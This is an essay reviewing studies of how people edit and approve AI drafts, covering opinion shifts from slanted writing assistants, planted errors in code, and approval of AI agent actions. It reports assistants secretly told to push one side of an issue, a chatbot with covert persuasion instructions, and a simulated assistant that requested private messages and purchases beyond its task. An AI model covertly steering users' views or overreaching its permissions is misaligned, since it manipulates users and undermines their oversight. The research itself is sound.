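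People might do better when trying to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. They supplied the details and had to spend at least two minutes making each draft reflect their personal style. They also wrote similar texts on their own.

Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own style (g = 0.55, in the standardised units used for the meta-analyses above), but the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing (g = 1.43). An edited text also resembled other people's edited texts more than its own editor's unaided work. Yet participants said the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. A language model measured the similarity, so the scores may reflect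 habits that the writers don't care about. Still, these editors seem to have been no better at noticing a draft's influence than the estate agents were at noticing the influence of a listing price.

### When a draft deserves to be kept

All of this is evidence that drafts change what people send, but it is weaker evidence that people approve them carelessly. If an employee would have written nearly the same email alone, keeping 95% of the draft just saves typing. Keeping that much is evidence against independent judgment only if the employee would have written something different, and even then they may have recognised that the draft was better.

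People also keep most of a draft when another person wrote it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had 297 people with a background in computer science edit research paper abstracts. Some received the published abstract and others a version by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant edited three abstracts. The researchers picked one of the three at random, and the participant received a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

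Among participants who did not know the source, the average edit was 245 characters for AI abstracts and 310 for human ones. The difference is statistically significant but not huge, and both edits are small for an abstract, which typically runs to well over a thousand characters. Much of the apparent deference to AI may therefore be the way people treat any competent draft. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be chance, so the lighter editing did no visible harm. Participants found the AI abstracts somewhat more readable, and they edited readable abstracts less, regardless of who had written them.

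Participants with doctorates did the opposite and edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience helps people spot the peculiarities of AI text. Firmer tastes among people with doctorates could also explain the result. The comparison was within a subgroup and can't show whether the extra edits improved the abstracts.

Participants did not edit the text more when told that an AI had written it. Their average edit fell to about 210 characters, compared with 248 for abstracts labelled as human, and neither the fall nor the remaining gap was statistically significant. But the kind of editing changed. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed the keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. When participants with at least a master's degree knew that the text came from an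 AI, restructuring's share of their editing was 16 percentage points lower and substitution's share was 19 points higher. Someone who swaps words one at a time may change many characters while accepting the AI's order of ideas. The AI abstracts were less coherent than the human ones before editing, and remained so afterwards.

Nobody in this trial wrote an abstract from scratch, so it can't show what participants would have produced alone. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) compared working from AI drafts with writing from scratch, and varied the quality of the drafts. Thirty beginners wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, for videos about two minutes long. Writing from scratch took 38 minutes on average. Working from a poor AI draft, produced by a simple instruction to describe the scene, took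 about 31 minutes, and working from a better one, produced by a system that followed professional guidelines, took about 14.

The AI's share of the finished description was 93% when participants were given the better draft and 67% when they were given the poorer one, on a measure that combines wording with timing and delivery. Although the participants were beginners, they deleted redundant passages from the poor drafts, moved descriptions to the right moment and rewrote a good deal. They kept so much of the better draft partly because they correctly judged its quality.

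Editors were much less reliable on details. In an origami video, the better draft told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience video, only two of 15 revised a sentence that put a circle in the wrong part of a neuron. Correcting the angle would hardly have affected retention, just like changing "can't" to "can".

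The clearest sign of the drafts' influence is that people who edited them were less likely to include a detail the drafts had omitted. One cooking video displays the instruction "1/2 tsp baking powder", which neither AI draft mentioned. Of the 16 people who described the video from scratch, 14 included it, compared with 5 of the 8 who edited the better draft and only 1 of the 6 who edited the poorer one. These groups are small, but they show that most beginners would have included the baking powder if they had no draft. Do and colleagues think the people with the poorer draft were too busy correcting other things. If so, a bad draft can do harm even when its editor distrusts it and rewrites much of it.

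The draft's wording could also influence the text that participants added. In a clip from the film *Tangled*, the poorer draft called Rapunzel "the woman". One participant added a sentence about her hiding behind some clothes, which the draft had missed, and also called her "the woman". A retention score would count nearly all of that sentence as the participant's own work.

### Reports that went through unedited

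*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest retention of AI drafts in any of these experiments. In the study, 71 university students looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant. They worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with several AI tools, one of which drafted a report of three or four sentences on each failure. The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word.

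The students would certainly have written different reports on their own, since the median report was 16 words long without AI and 52 with it. One student felt more connected to the reports they had written themselves, and said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". But the students had 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could, so editing a report would have left less time to find the next one. A 52-word account of a failure may well also be more useful than a 16-word one. Nobody had checked how many of the 150 reports needed a correction, so it's impossible to tell from the number submitted unedited how many mistakes the students missed.

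The students also had to classify each failure and rate its severity after another AI tool had given its assessment. When that tool reported a failure, their category matched the tool's in 264 of 275 cases and their severity rating in 222. They therefore disagreed with the AI's severity rating in about one case in five, but changed only one report in 16. People may be readier to disagree when they have to enter an answer themselves than when they only have to approve a finished paragraph. A rating may also be easier to change than a paragraph.

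The students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with AI help, compared with 14% without it. Some of that increase may come from the AI's suggested ratings. But other tools had helped the students provoke the shopping assistant, so they were rating different conversations, and Park and colleagues rightly don't attribute the whole increase to the suggested ratings.

### Light use of a draft

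The share of a draft that a person keeps doesn't prove how good their judgment was. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who worked from an AI system's draft of a long business form. Only 7.9% of the system's answer text survived into the submitted version, and the paper concludes that the draft served as scaffolding. That may be right, but the professional could also have kept the system's main claims in new words, like an employee who rewrites every sentence of a draft but still makes the offer it contains. Some of the rewriting also required no disagreement with the system, which had left placeholders for a person to fill in with prices.

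### Doctors' replies to simulated patients

In an earlier experiment, run in 2023, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, 2024) looked at the content of replies as well as their wording. They gave six cancer doctors in Boston messages from simulated patients, drawn from a set of 100 scenarios. The doctors first wrote replies as they normally would. They then edited drafts by GPT-4, a much older model than the ones in the email experiment, until the replies were fit to send.

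The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The distance each reply moved can be expressed as a share of the distance it could have moved:

share of the gap closed = (edited − unaided) ÷ (draft − unaided)

For length, this is (160 − 34) ÷ (169 − 34), or about 0.93. Length is a crude measure, because a doctor who normally writes 34 words may be short of time and welcome the extra text. But the content followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues sorted it into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. The mix of categories in the edited replies differed clearly from the mix in the doctors' own replies, while any difference from the drafts was too small to detect.

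Agreement between doctors also rose, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 on their own replies to 0.52 on the edited drafts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be an improvement, since patients with the same problem should probably get similar advice. Because the doctors agreed so little on their own replies, there was no single "doctor's answer" for the drafts to displace. However, two doctors who edit the same draft are not working independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is correct.

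Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing, so the doctors had good reason to keep many of them. Harvard Medical School's AIM program nonetheless calls the results "pre-clinical evidence of anchoring" in *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*. The six doctors always wrote their own replies first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the results. None of the replies went to a real patient, although hospitals have since used such drafts with real patients.

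The worrying change is in the replies' instructions to patients. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to include an instruction to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the doctor's next steps. The doctors completed 156 assessments of the 100 drafts, with 56 drafts assessed by two doctors. In 11 assessments they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one a risk of death, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. The doctors could evidently recognise a dangerous draft when asked about it in a survey. But an accurate and kind reply can still leave out an instruction to come in that the doctor would have given when writing alone, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

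## Experiments on whether the writer's opinions change

People who approve a draft check its judgments against their own, so the check weakens if reading the draft changes what they think. For example, if a drafted reply fails to tell a patient to come in, the doctor can notice the omission only if they still think the patient should come in.

A text can take a position that its sender does not hold. In the email experiment, the indirect draft of the objection to the data collection plan only asked the boss to reconsider the timing and procedure. An employee who thinks the whole plan is a mistake might send that draft to be polite and still say so if the boss asks. Another who started with the same view might come to believe, after reading the draft, that the timing was the only real problem. Their emails would be identical and get the same retention score. Rereading the draft more slowly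 could lead the first employee to correct it, but it wouldn't help the second, who would be comparing the draft with an opinion it helped to form.

Suppose an approver corrects any draft whose position is more than 1 point from their own on a five-point scale, and reading a draft moves their opinion a fifth of the way toward it. A draft that was 1.2 points away is then only 0.96 points away when they decide, so they approve it. More generally:

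smallest gap that leads to a correction = tolerance ÷ (1 − share of the gap that the opinion moves)

Suppose an approver accepts drafts within 1 point of their own opinion. If reading a draft moves their opinion a fifth of the way toward the draft's position, they will approve drafts up to 1.25 points from their original opinion. If it moves them halfway, they will approve drafts up to 2 points away, even though their tolerance is still 1 point.

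Writers can be right to change their minds, since a draft may contain a good argument. A shift in opinion also doesn't stop an employee from noticing that their 15 hours have become 50 in the draft. The danger is to judgments, such as whether a plan is sensible or a job candidate is capable.

### An assistant that took sides on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on whether writing with AI changes the writer's opinions, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey text, which they could accept word by word with the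 tab key. Hidden instructions told the model to argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group and that it is bad when assisting the other.

Five hundred independent judges then labelled the opinions in the posts, sentence by sentence. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's view, whether that view was that social media is good or that it is bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, each assisted group's average differed from the control group's by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

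A later survey asked participants for their own view. In the control group, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

Opinions therefore shifted less than half as much as the texts did. The true difference between the two shifts may be smaller, because one survey answer is a noisier measure than five judged sentences. Still, ten more people in every hundred gave the favourable answer, which is a large change for a writing task of a few minutes. That figure also suggests that most participants would have answered the same way without the assistant.

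Haste explains some of the effect on the texts. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted posts, which differed from the control group's by 0.38 points on average. The posts of those who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20 points. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any of the assistant's text, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant, so most people did not simply accept its suggestions.

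Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. Approvers may therefore be least likely to notice a slant toward what they already believe.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed beforehand. Even these recollections differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations, though a difference that small could be due to chance. If the difference is real, some participants misremembered their earlier opinion, which would have kept them from noticing that it had changed.

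### Five more topics, with opinions measured beforehand

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments by members of the same team, with 2,582 participants in all. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly fixed their plans in advance. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

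In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. One group wrote alone. Another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions on testing with questions on unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose.

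On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used an AI autocomplete assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. One participant began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view", and the assistant continued that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

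The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's earlier and later views. The assisted participants moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group did not. Measuring opinions in advance is an important improvement on the 2023 experiment because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of an earlier view. The gap of several weeks also made it harder for people to repeat their previous answer just to be consistent.

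About 30% of the assisted participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own comment, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", is a little weaker because it could describe an average over everyone. If the 30% had not moved at all, the others would have had to move by about 0.64 points to produce the overall shift of 0.45. Participants also chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused may have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If that happened here too, the refusers probably began further from the AI's position, which would make a shift among them more striking.

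About three-quarters of the assisted participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they began writing and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

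The experiment divided 1,097 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit from the warnings, but they clearly didn't solve the problem. A person who hears that an assistant is biased still has to work out which of their thoughts it has affected, and by how much. They have no reason to reject a suggestion they accepted because it seemed true, and if they think they weren't influenced, they see nothing to correct.

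### Where the influence might come from

The simplest explanation is that the assistant's arguments persuaded some participants, perhaps by raising benefits or harms they had not considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the change, because the posts were slanted from the first sentence rather than becoming more slanted gradually, and because few participants noticed the slant. Neither point rules out persuasion by argument, since a single good argument can persuade someone at once, and people can learn from a one-sided source without noticing that it is one-sided.

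The group that read a list of arguments provides a better test of whether the arguments alone changed people's opinions. Reading the list had less effect than writing with the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting the AI's viewpoints into their own writing. That seems plausible, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The list appeared once, before anyone had started writing, and was easy to skim. The suggestions kept appearing while people were in the middle of a sentence, so they may have received more attention.

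Writing could change opinions in several ways. Williams-Ceci mentioned three to Dolan:

- People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance).
- They may infer their opinion from the text, as they would infer someone else's (self-perception).
- The AI's viewpoints may come to mind more easily when the survey asks for an opinion (biased scanning).

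Biased scanning closely resembles the selective accessibility account of anchoring, and it could easily affect writers who accepted no suggestions. Dissonance and self-perception require the writer to have produced a slanted text, so at first sight they can't explain a shift in those writers.

However, people who reject every suggestion can still write a slanted text. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had 1.65 times higher odds of writing about that topic in words they typed themselves. The writers' own choice of topic explains some of this association, because the assistant continues whatever they have begun. But the experiment assigned assistants at random, and people given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying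 and loneliness than people without an assistant.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people straight after a similar task while showing them a replay of their session. One had planned to write mostly about the positive side of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then searched their own life for examples to support it. This fits theories of self-persuasion, in which people are more convinced by arguments they have made or developed themselves.

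A third interviewee told Bhat and colleagues that they had moved away from a neutral position but weren't worried, because they could always undo anything they disagreed with. The interviewee could still do so, but had less reason to once they no longer disagreed.

The interviews suggest that writers who saw suggestions asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence in front of them instead of what they thought. The timings in the logs support this. On average, the assistant wrote 31% of an assisted participant's text, yet assisted participants finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. The researchers estimate that assisted participants spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions.

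These effects can change decisions as well as survey answers. The University of Chicago describes an experiment by Mina Lee, Alicia Liu and Xuechunzi Bai in which 672 people read two closely matched résumés, from "Jennifer" and "John", and then wrote evaluations from memory while an AI assistant suggested phrases. When the phrases about Jennifer were neutral or stressed her warmth, participants recommended a lower salary for her than for John. When the phrases stressed her competence, as in "confidence in financial math", the salary gap largely disappeared and participants rated her more competent.

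Most people would welcome that result, but a manager who had thought Jennifer was the weaker candidate would have less reason to object to an AI-written evaluation that praised her. Here too, it is hard to rule out that the suggestions persuaded participants by giving them information. The résumés were no longer on the screen, so participants may have taken a suggested phrase as a reminder of something they had read.

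In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), participants wrote essays recommending a career for a person described in a short biography. They chose a career that matched gender stereotypes in 71% of essays written with a biased assistant, 39% of those written with a neutral assistant, and 45% of those in the control group. Because the recommendation was part of the essay, the difference could reflect what the writers believed or only what they wrote. Researchers need a measure outside the text to distinguish the two.

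### Assistants with no orders to take sides

The two opinion studies used assistants instructed to argue for one side. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. Most office software has no such instructions, so its influence is probably weaker, though it may still have a slant.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models real posts on contested topics. They told the models to improve the writing while preserving its voice and meaning, and did not tell them to persuade. In an invented example from the paper, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, and the improved version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI".

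The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled posts that people had labelled as against or in favour. Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, moved posts toward "in favour" on feminism and every other topic in the main test except atheism. Other models mostly did the same. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) adds that the models shifted posts toward supporting gun control and marijuana legalisation and opposing the death penalty.

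The main analysis left out any edit that moved the post to the other side of the question, because users would be unlikely to share it. An approver who checked only whether the post was still for or against would therefore have passed the edits behind the reported shifts. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance may not help much either. When Röttger and colleagues did this explicitly, the exaggeration readers perceived fell only from 7.4 to 6.2 points out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

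No person approved these edits, and the study measured texts, not their writers' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen to opinions across a social network. In the model, people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions that appear in their contacts' posts, after an AI system has edited those posts. In the simplest version, everyone gives the same weight λ to their original opinion, influence between contacts balances out, and each edit moves a post a share p of the way toward the AI's own position. The long-run shift in average opinion is then:

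long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ) × p)

The one-off shift is the average change from editing everyone's original opinion once. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3 and each edit moves a post a fifth of the way, the multiplier on the one-off shift is 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.14), or about 1.6. With a weight of 0.1, it is about 3.2. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60% of users had their posts edited, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

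The simulation behind these figures assumes that users accept every edit, so the results would be smaller if real users corrected some of them. It also assumes that people are influenced by other people's edited posts but not by their own. The co-writing experiments suggest that this omits part of the effect.

A company can also introduce a slant without its users knowing. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature and used Grok, X's AI model, to provide context for 78 posts about abortion. Grok's responses supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers traced this largely to one line in the instructions, where X asks for "challenging mainstream narratives". The feature explains posts instead of drafting them, but people who send AI-written drafts could be just as unaware of a similar line in a writing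 assistant's instructions.

### How long a shift lasts

Neither of the two opinion studies followed people for weeks after the writing task. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research in this field, found that nearly all experiments measured persuasion immediately. The longer studies mostly concern conversations with chatbots, and they suggest that much of the effect fades.

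In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a pilot with 4,423 people that is closer to everyday use. A chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health whenever the topic came up. At week 3, its users' attitudes had moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

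*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides some evidence the other way. Participants rated how immoral certain acts were before and after a chatbot argued for more lenient moral standards. Their average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 straight afterwards, and was 6.97 at a later follow-up. But that comparison included only 47 people, so it should count for less than the larger studies.

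When a shift in opinion fades, the risk to public opinion falls more than the risk to approval decisions. A shift that lasts ten minutes can still affect an approver who reads a draft and sends it straight away. It would matter much less if the approver returned to the draft a few weeks later, but most emails have to be sent sooner than that.

### Approving a complete draft

The co-writing experiments used suggestions that appeared while people typed, whereas an approver usually receives a finished text. There are good reasons to expect a finished draft to change opinions less. Its reader doesn't have to develop the AI's arguments or find examples for them, and in the experiments a list of arguments changed opinions less than an assistant did. A one-sided case may also be easier to recognise when all of it is visible. And someone who has typed "tell her pie" has taken a position before the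 draft arrives.

On the other hand, participants in the 2023 experiment took less than a third of their text from the assistant, while a finished draft contains a whole argument and its conclusion, all of which the approver sends under their own name. If people infer their opinions from what they have said, sending a signed message could influence the approver's opinion more than accepting a few phrases would.

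The participants were also paid a small fee to write about public issues, so the results could overstate or understate the effect on office workers. A professional who has thought about a question for years probably has a firmer opinion than someone given five minutes to discuss fracking. But much office correspondence is about matters the sender has barely formed a view on, such as whether a supplier's excuse is reasonable.

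Finished texts can change readers' minds. Röttger and colleagues had 7,996 people rate their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. Paragraphs by AI models moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people wrote alone. The advantage was 2.9 points when the AI paragraph strongly distorted how the original writer came across, and there was no clear advantage when it distorted this only slightly. But these readers were judging a stranger's paragraph, so they had no reason to ask whether it expressed their own view, and they didn't have to put their name to it.

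Approving one complete draft probably changes a person's opinion less than writing with a biased assistant does, though an approver may read dozens of drafts in a day. A direct test would measure people's opinions, wait some weeks, have one group approve finished drafts and another write with suggestions, and then measure opinions again. It could also help explain why so many writers in the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than the one they had written. The AI's paragraph may have better expressed what they already thought, or their opinion may have moved toward it as they read it.

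## Tests with planted errors

The most direct way to test whether people would still approve a draft if it were wrong is to plant an error in it, such as a meeting on the wrong day or a command that deletes the wrong folder. These errors have a known right answer. Opinions don't, so a writer who moves half a point toward an assistant's view hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The mammogram and emissions experiments planted errors in suggested categories and numbers. Other studies have planted them in finished work and in actions that an agent asks permission to take.

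Errors that occur naturally are harder to count than planted ones. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of responses from a medical model called AMIE. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified its hallucinations most of the time, which is encouraging evidence that experts can catch errors in text. But the 6.5% also depends on what cardiologists noticed, so it could leave out invented details that all of them missed.

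### Why a test also needs sound drafts

An approver who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. To tell judgment from general suspicion, researchers need to know how often the same people refuse drafts that have nothing wrong with them:

discrimination = share of faulty items refused − share of sound items refused

Discrimination is 1 for a perfect approver. It is 0 for someone who approves everything, refuses everything or decides by tossing a coin.

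In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct. They rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions and 26.1% of the right ones, so their discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was only 0.23.

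One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion for it looked sensible but failed if the first list contained a duplicate, and only 10% of programmers rejected it. For another function, match_parens, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but the same share rejected the right one. Discrimination between right and wrong assertions was close to zero for both functions, despite the different catch rates. About 14 programmers on average judged each assertion, so the individual figures are rough, but they suggest that people were often responding to whether a line looked right.

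### Code that had passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in code that a coding agent appeared to have finished. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves intermediate Python programmers, each had six short tasks, such as adding up a gym member's charges. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could move on, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

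The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect: it was wrong but still passed the checks. In the last two it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, and it is not a reliable forecast for any particular office.

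Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, which means few of the failures came from doing only those checks. But in 23 tasks they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk that the task's requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five tasks, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The other 26 tasks succeeded, as did two without a targeted test.

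The biggest loss was in deciding what to check. Someone reviewing draft code that handles back-to-back classes has to think of testing a class that ends at 10:00 with another that starts at 10:00. Rereading the code more patiently might not produce that idea. Similarly, an employee who reviews an email for tone will not discover that the deadline in the second line is wrong.

Skill probably helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and Murali found no link between experience and accuracy in their larger group, which makes the benefit of expertise less certain. Dissanayake and colleagues detected no effect of experience with AI agents.

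Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to run extra checks than before, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant said the first results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Office workers who approve drafts seldom get this kind of feedback partway through the day.

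Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people alert and that the alertness fades after a single success, but they call the evidence suggestive because the second figure comes from six people.

The size of this effect is doubtful for another reason. Participants who reached the silent defect before the visible failure fixed it about 39% of the time. If alertness had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, and it is hard to see why it fell to 9%. Adjusting for the difficulty of each task did not remove the difference between the two sequences, but six people could easily have been unusual in some other way. I would put little weight on the exact figures. The safer reading is that one obvious failure gives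 approvers no lasting protection against the next hidden one.

### Confidence and catching errors

In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. On the scheduling task, which 11 of 12 people got wrong, average confidence was 4.08. Kaufman and Murali similarly found that confidence stayed close to 4 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not the programmer had judged it correctly.

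Someone who misses every error in a faulty draft finds nothing wrong, just like someone who checks a sound draft, so both have the same experience to base their confidence on.

Incomplete explanations can mislead reviewers. Kaufman and Murali gave some of their assertions plain-English comments, some of which left out a condition. Programmers who saw an incomplete comment were less accurate than those who saw an exact one, and more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Something similar may happen with prose. In the abstract-editing experiment by Hazra and colleagues, participants who didn't know the source were more confident in their edits to AI-written abstracts than in their edits to human-written ones, although the abstracts contained no planted errors.

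Questions about effort were a little more useful than questions about confidence. Sixteen of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing answers from the same person, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. People's general claims about checking are even less useful. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check AI output. They may well do so, but the programmers also made extra checks in 65 tasks and fixed only 28 defects.

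Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had caught an error. Tasks in which they fixed the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the five-minute difference must have been spent on the repair. In the assertion experiment, repair time did not affect the comparison because programmers only had to judge whether an assertion was correct. They took 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

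Making people wait would not necessarily help them catch more errors. When ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, they often built a counterexample to confirm a suspicion they already had. So suspicion may have caused much of the extra time, and someone who suspected nothing could look at the same line for another half-minute and still accept it.

### One dangerous command among many

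The largest test of this kind comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's coding agent would no longer ask the user to approve each action by default. Instead, it would pass each action to a classifier, an automated check that blocks actions it rates as dangerous. Evidence that people are poor at approving actions supports that decision, and the change also lets the agent work longer without interruption.

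A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, so we can't calculate how well either distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones.

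About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner than a careful tester, and would have been more likely to approve the command at any point. Unless the experimenters chose the command's position at random, part of the drop could come from differences between the testers who reached the later prompts and those who didn't.

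The test environment is a more serious limitation. Testers were not working on their own code, so they had no files to lose. A programmer who would stop a command that wiped a year of work might reasonably approve it on a machine the vendor had set up for the test. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual, and here the great majority still approved. The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve a dangerous command without objecting, but much weaker evidence that 86% of programmers would do so with their own projects at stake.

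### People who refused most of the overreach

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study from the same month, found much better results with people who had no software background. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by asking to read the user's private messages or buy a $25 lounge pass.

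In the simplest version, 34 participants had to allow or deny each action as it came up. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests (40.3%) and 94% of the necessary actions. Their discrimination, the difference between those two rates, was about 0.54, more than twice that of the programmers judging assertions.

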